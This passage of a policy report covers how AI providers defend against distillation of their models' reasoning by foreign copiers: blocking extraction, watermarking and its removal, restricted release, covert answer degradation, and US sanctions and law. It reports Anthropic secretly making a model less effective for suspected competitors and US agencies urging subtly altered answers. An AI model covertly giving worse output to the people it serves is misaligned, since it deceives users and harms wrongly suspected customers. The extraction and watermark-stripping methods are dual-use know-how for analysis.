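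| OpenAI: attempts that recovered reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |
| Anthropic: reasoning tokens that distillers extracted | 100% | 1 to 10% |

OpenAI's figures come from its own simulated attacks, while Anthropic's refer to real campaigns. The 0.2% figure is the most impressive, but a copier would presumably switch to whichever method still worked best. If attempts succeed independently, a copier who once needed about two attempts per trace now needs about 111. This 60-fold increase happens to fall within the "10 to 100 times" range that Anthropic gave in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

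Needing extra attempts deters copiers only if each attempt costs something. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. If an attempt costs five cents, the price of one trace rises from about nine cents to $5.56, because it takes about 111 attempts. That is still well below the $100 assumed earlier for an expert's solution, so the price alone might not stop a rich company. The copier's greater risk is detection, since the provider could notice any of those suspicious requests.

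Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) calls the evidence for its 90 to 99% reduction "early". The company can count only the extraction it detects, and copiers can still collect Claude's final answers. Even a reduction that large might not be enough. If a copier used to collect 100 billion tokens of reasoning, it would now get between 1 billion and 10 billion. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1, which is less than the top of that range.

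These defences are much less effective against an adversary who wants a surrogate model for studying Western systems. Angell and colleagues made their student models more like the teacher models without using a huge number of accounts or any hidden reasoning.

The new check forces some honest developers to rewrite their software. Many programs shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools during a conversation, and the check can reject any of these changes. Developers can have the affected reasoning removed, but Anthropic warns that the model may then use significantly more tokens. Anthropic has released tools that make the common changes without triggering the check.

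O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents, since it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A company that can't read it may not stop the agent before it deletes something important. Summaries provide some of this information, and the provider can monitor the full text, but the provider doesn't know what each customer's agent is supposed to do. Anthropic's main justification for withholding the reasoning is that copied models can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. It alleges that Z.AI distilled hacking skills from leading American models. This risk is a good reason to withhold reasoning from anonymous accounts, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a hospital or bank that has proved who it is.

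### Altering the answers

The US agencies advise companies to "subtly alter" the responses their models give to suspected copiers. A copier that doesn't notice trains on worse data and may waste a lot of computing power. Altered answers could also ruin a surrogate, which has to match the original's behaviour.

Anthropic tried a similar idea against a different group when it launched Fable 5 in June. It disclosed that the model would become less effective, without notice, for people using it to develop competing models. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Requests that looked like distillation received a visible safeguard instead.

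Anthropic soon apologised. In a statement that Willison quoted the next day, it said hidden safeguards were quicker to build because nobody could probe them. But it called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should know which safeguards were in place. Three months later, the agencies nevertheless recommended hidden changes for suspected distillers.

Giving a wrongly suspected customer subtly worse answers does more harm than blocking them. A blocked customer can complain or use another model, but one who gets a subtly worse answer may build it into a product. Some copiers also check for tampering, according to the same advisory, and they can compare one provider's answers with another's.

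Researchers have looked for ways to make a model's text less useful for copying without honest readers noticing much difference. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman and colleagues changed a model's word choices so that its reasoning traces became poorer training material while its answers remained useful. But a copier can follow distillation with reinforcement learning, and Javaheri and colleagues found in tests on small models that defences against distillation "easily break" at that stage. Training on problems with checkable answers can correct the flaws the student model picked up from the altered text. This would be harder for tasks whose results are hard to check.

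### Marking the answers

A provider could also put a hidden statistical mark in its text to help prove later that somebody had trained a model on it. At each word, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half, and the provider's model chooses words from one half slightly more often. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the same bias.

Suppose 51% of a suspected student's words come from the favoured half. In 1,000 words, that is ten more than expected, which would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. In 100,000 words, it is 1,000 more than expected, which would happen by chance less than one time in a billion. Developers accused of copying often publish their models' weights, so an investigator could generate enough text for the test.

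In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues tested whether watermarks in one model's output can reveal that another model, the student, was trained on it. They could detect this training with less than a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. But in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues completely removed the watermark the student inherited, either through targeted rewriting of the training text or by correcting the student's word choices after training. The second method also preserved what the student had learned.

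A mark is therefore most useful against copiers who don't expect it. But it can't show how the student's developer obtained the text. Moonshot could say it found marked Claude answers on public websites, and the test alone couldn't disprove this.

### Holding back the strongest models

Restricting a model's release is the most reliable defence, because copiers can't distil a model they can't query. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations at first. If it had sold the model to everyone a few months later, the restriction would have delayed copiers by those few months, but everyone else outside the chosen group would also have had to wait for access.

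Providers can restrict what customers see instead of whom they serve. A copier could learn something from the repairs that Mythos 5's code-scanning service suggests, but it couldn't ask the service for 10,000 explanations of a skill it wanted to teach its own model. This kind of interface suits a single task, so it wouldn't work for customers who want a general assistant.

No company can solve the problem alone by restricting its own models. Anthropic warns that distillers can move to a less protected competitor. CNAS also points out that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities into its own model, the others can freely distil that model.

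### What Washington has done

The White House set out its policy on 23 April in memorandum NSTM-4, which Michael Kratsios sent to the heads of federal agencies. According to ASIS International, the administration planned to tell American companies about foreign distillation attempts, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable. A response in Lawfare expressed doubt that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. Axios noted that the accusation of distillation could complicate President Trump's planned visit to Beijing.

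A day earlier the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would have the State Department regularly investigate distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible. Officials would then have to decide whether to add each one to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The president could also impose blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it.

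*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the US government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List in response to the distillation allegations. There appears to be no public record of such a listing since.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Promises companies information and help with coordination | In effect since April; contains no penalties |
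| H.R. 8283 | Names offenders and allows sanctions | A House committee backed it in April; not law |
| H.R. 10670, the China FIREWALL Act | Stops federal agencies using Chinese models or software built on them | Sponsors introduced it on 1 October; not law |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Stops the Pentagon using listed Chinese models and models derived from them | Proposed; not law |
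| Entity listing for distillation | Restricts exports to the developer | None publicly known |
| Sanctions for distillation | Cut the developer off from American business | Threatened in July; none publicly known |

Bills that Congress hasn't passed before the next Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. The government has imposed two related measures this autumn, but neither punishes distillation. The State Department sanctioned Linwei Ding's business network over stolen documents, and the November rule on data centres concerned chips.

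An entity listing might not achieve much by itself. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, for allegedly helping to modernise China's military, yet the US agencies say that by mid-2026 it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat API access to a model as covered by the list. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would change that.

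Proposals from Just Security and CNAS call for the president to declare a national emergency, which would allow wider sanctions, and to increase the pressure in stages. The Just Security proposal would begin by listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then stop American cloud companies from providing computing power to train their models. The CNAS proposal would first sanction resellers and forbid American companies to provide AI services to designated Chinese developers. Both proposals keep full blocking sanctions on the developers in reserve.

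CNAS's proposed ban on services would add little to Anthropic's rules, since Anthropic already refuses Chinese customers and the alleged copiers used false accounts. Blocking sanctions on the developers would be much more serious. American cloud companies might have to reconsider hosting Moonshot's or DeepSeek's open models, and foreign banks might avoid the developers for fear of losing American business.

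### Are a model's answers property?

The legal case against distillation is stronger on how the copiers got access than on what they took. US copyright protects only works with human authors, so text that Claude wrote by itself is unlikely to qualify. Just Security calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted answers count as trade secrets. A company would have to argue that answers it sells to millions of customers are secret, though it could make a better argument about hidden reasoning.

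Anthropic's terms of service clearly forbid such copying, but they bind only those who agree to them, and a developer that buys answers from a reseller may never have done so. Suing a Chinese company in an American court would also be slow, with little prospect of collecting damages.

Prosecutors have a stronger case when copiers use false accounts. CNAS thinks using them may amount to wire fraud or to unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Microsoft brought a civil case in December 2024 against people who resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, and the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. Prosecutors could charge somebody in China, but they would struggle to bring that person to trial.

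In 2025 Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Congress it should criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service. Such a law could also criminalize a student's breach of a website's rules, unless Congress limited it to large, deceptive campaigns.

### Objections to a crackdown

Nathan Lambert warns in Interconnects that loose talk of "distillation attacks" endangers ordinary research and open models. Prominent early research on reasoning used Gemini's outputs, and the open model Olmo 3 relied on distillation. CNAS's narrow definition of adversarial distillation would protect most academic work if lawmakers adopted it.

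The Senate's defence bill also covers models whose training outputs are "substantially derived" from those of the listed Chinese companies, including through distillation. The American model Inkling was trained partly with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so the Pentagon might have to decide whether Inkling counts as Chinese.

Another objection, which Just Security acknowledges as obvious, is that American developers also trained on other people's work, often without asking. The objection weakens the claim that a model's answers belong to the company that sells them, but it doesn't excuse using 25,000 false accounts.

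Supporters and opponents of sanctions disagree about whether companies' own defences are enough. Just Security argued that these defences could never deter copiers, who have much to gain and almost nothing to lose. David Sacks, a prominent adviser on AI, has since suggested that technical defences could make government action less urgent. Anthropic's October figures partly support his view, but they cover only one company over a short period.

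Forecasts for the Chinese developers vary just as widely. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a bleak outlook for them as American companies and officials act at the same time. If Interconnected is right that Chinese suppliers of expert-written data would grow to fill the gap, at least part of the setback would be temporary. A company with plenty of money could replace Claude's worked examples fairly quickly, but it would probably take longer to replace Claude as a grader for difficult software projects.

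Sanctions also risk retaliation. In late July, China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reported a warning to Washington, and China's commerce ministry repeated its threat of countermeasures in September. China can't do much to Anthropic or OpenAI directly, because they have little business there. Just Security considers restrictions on critical minerals the more serious danger, because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths and little protection against a long interruption in supply.
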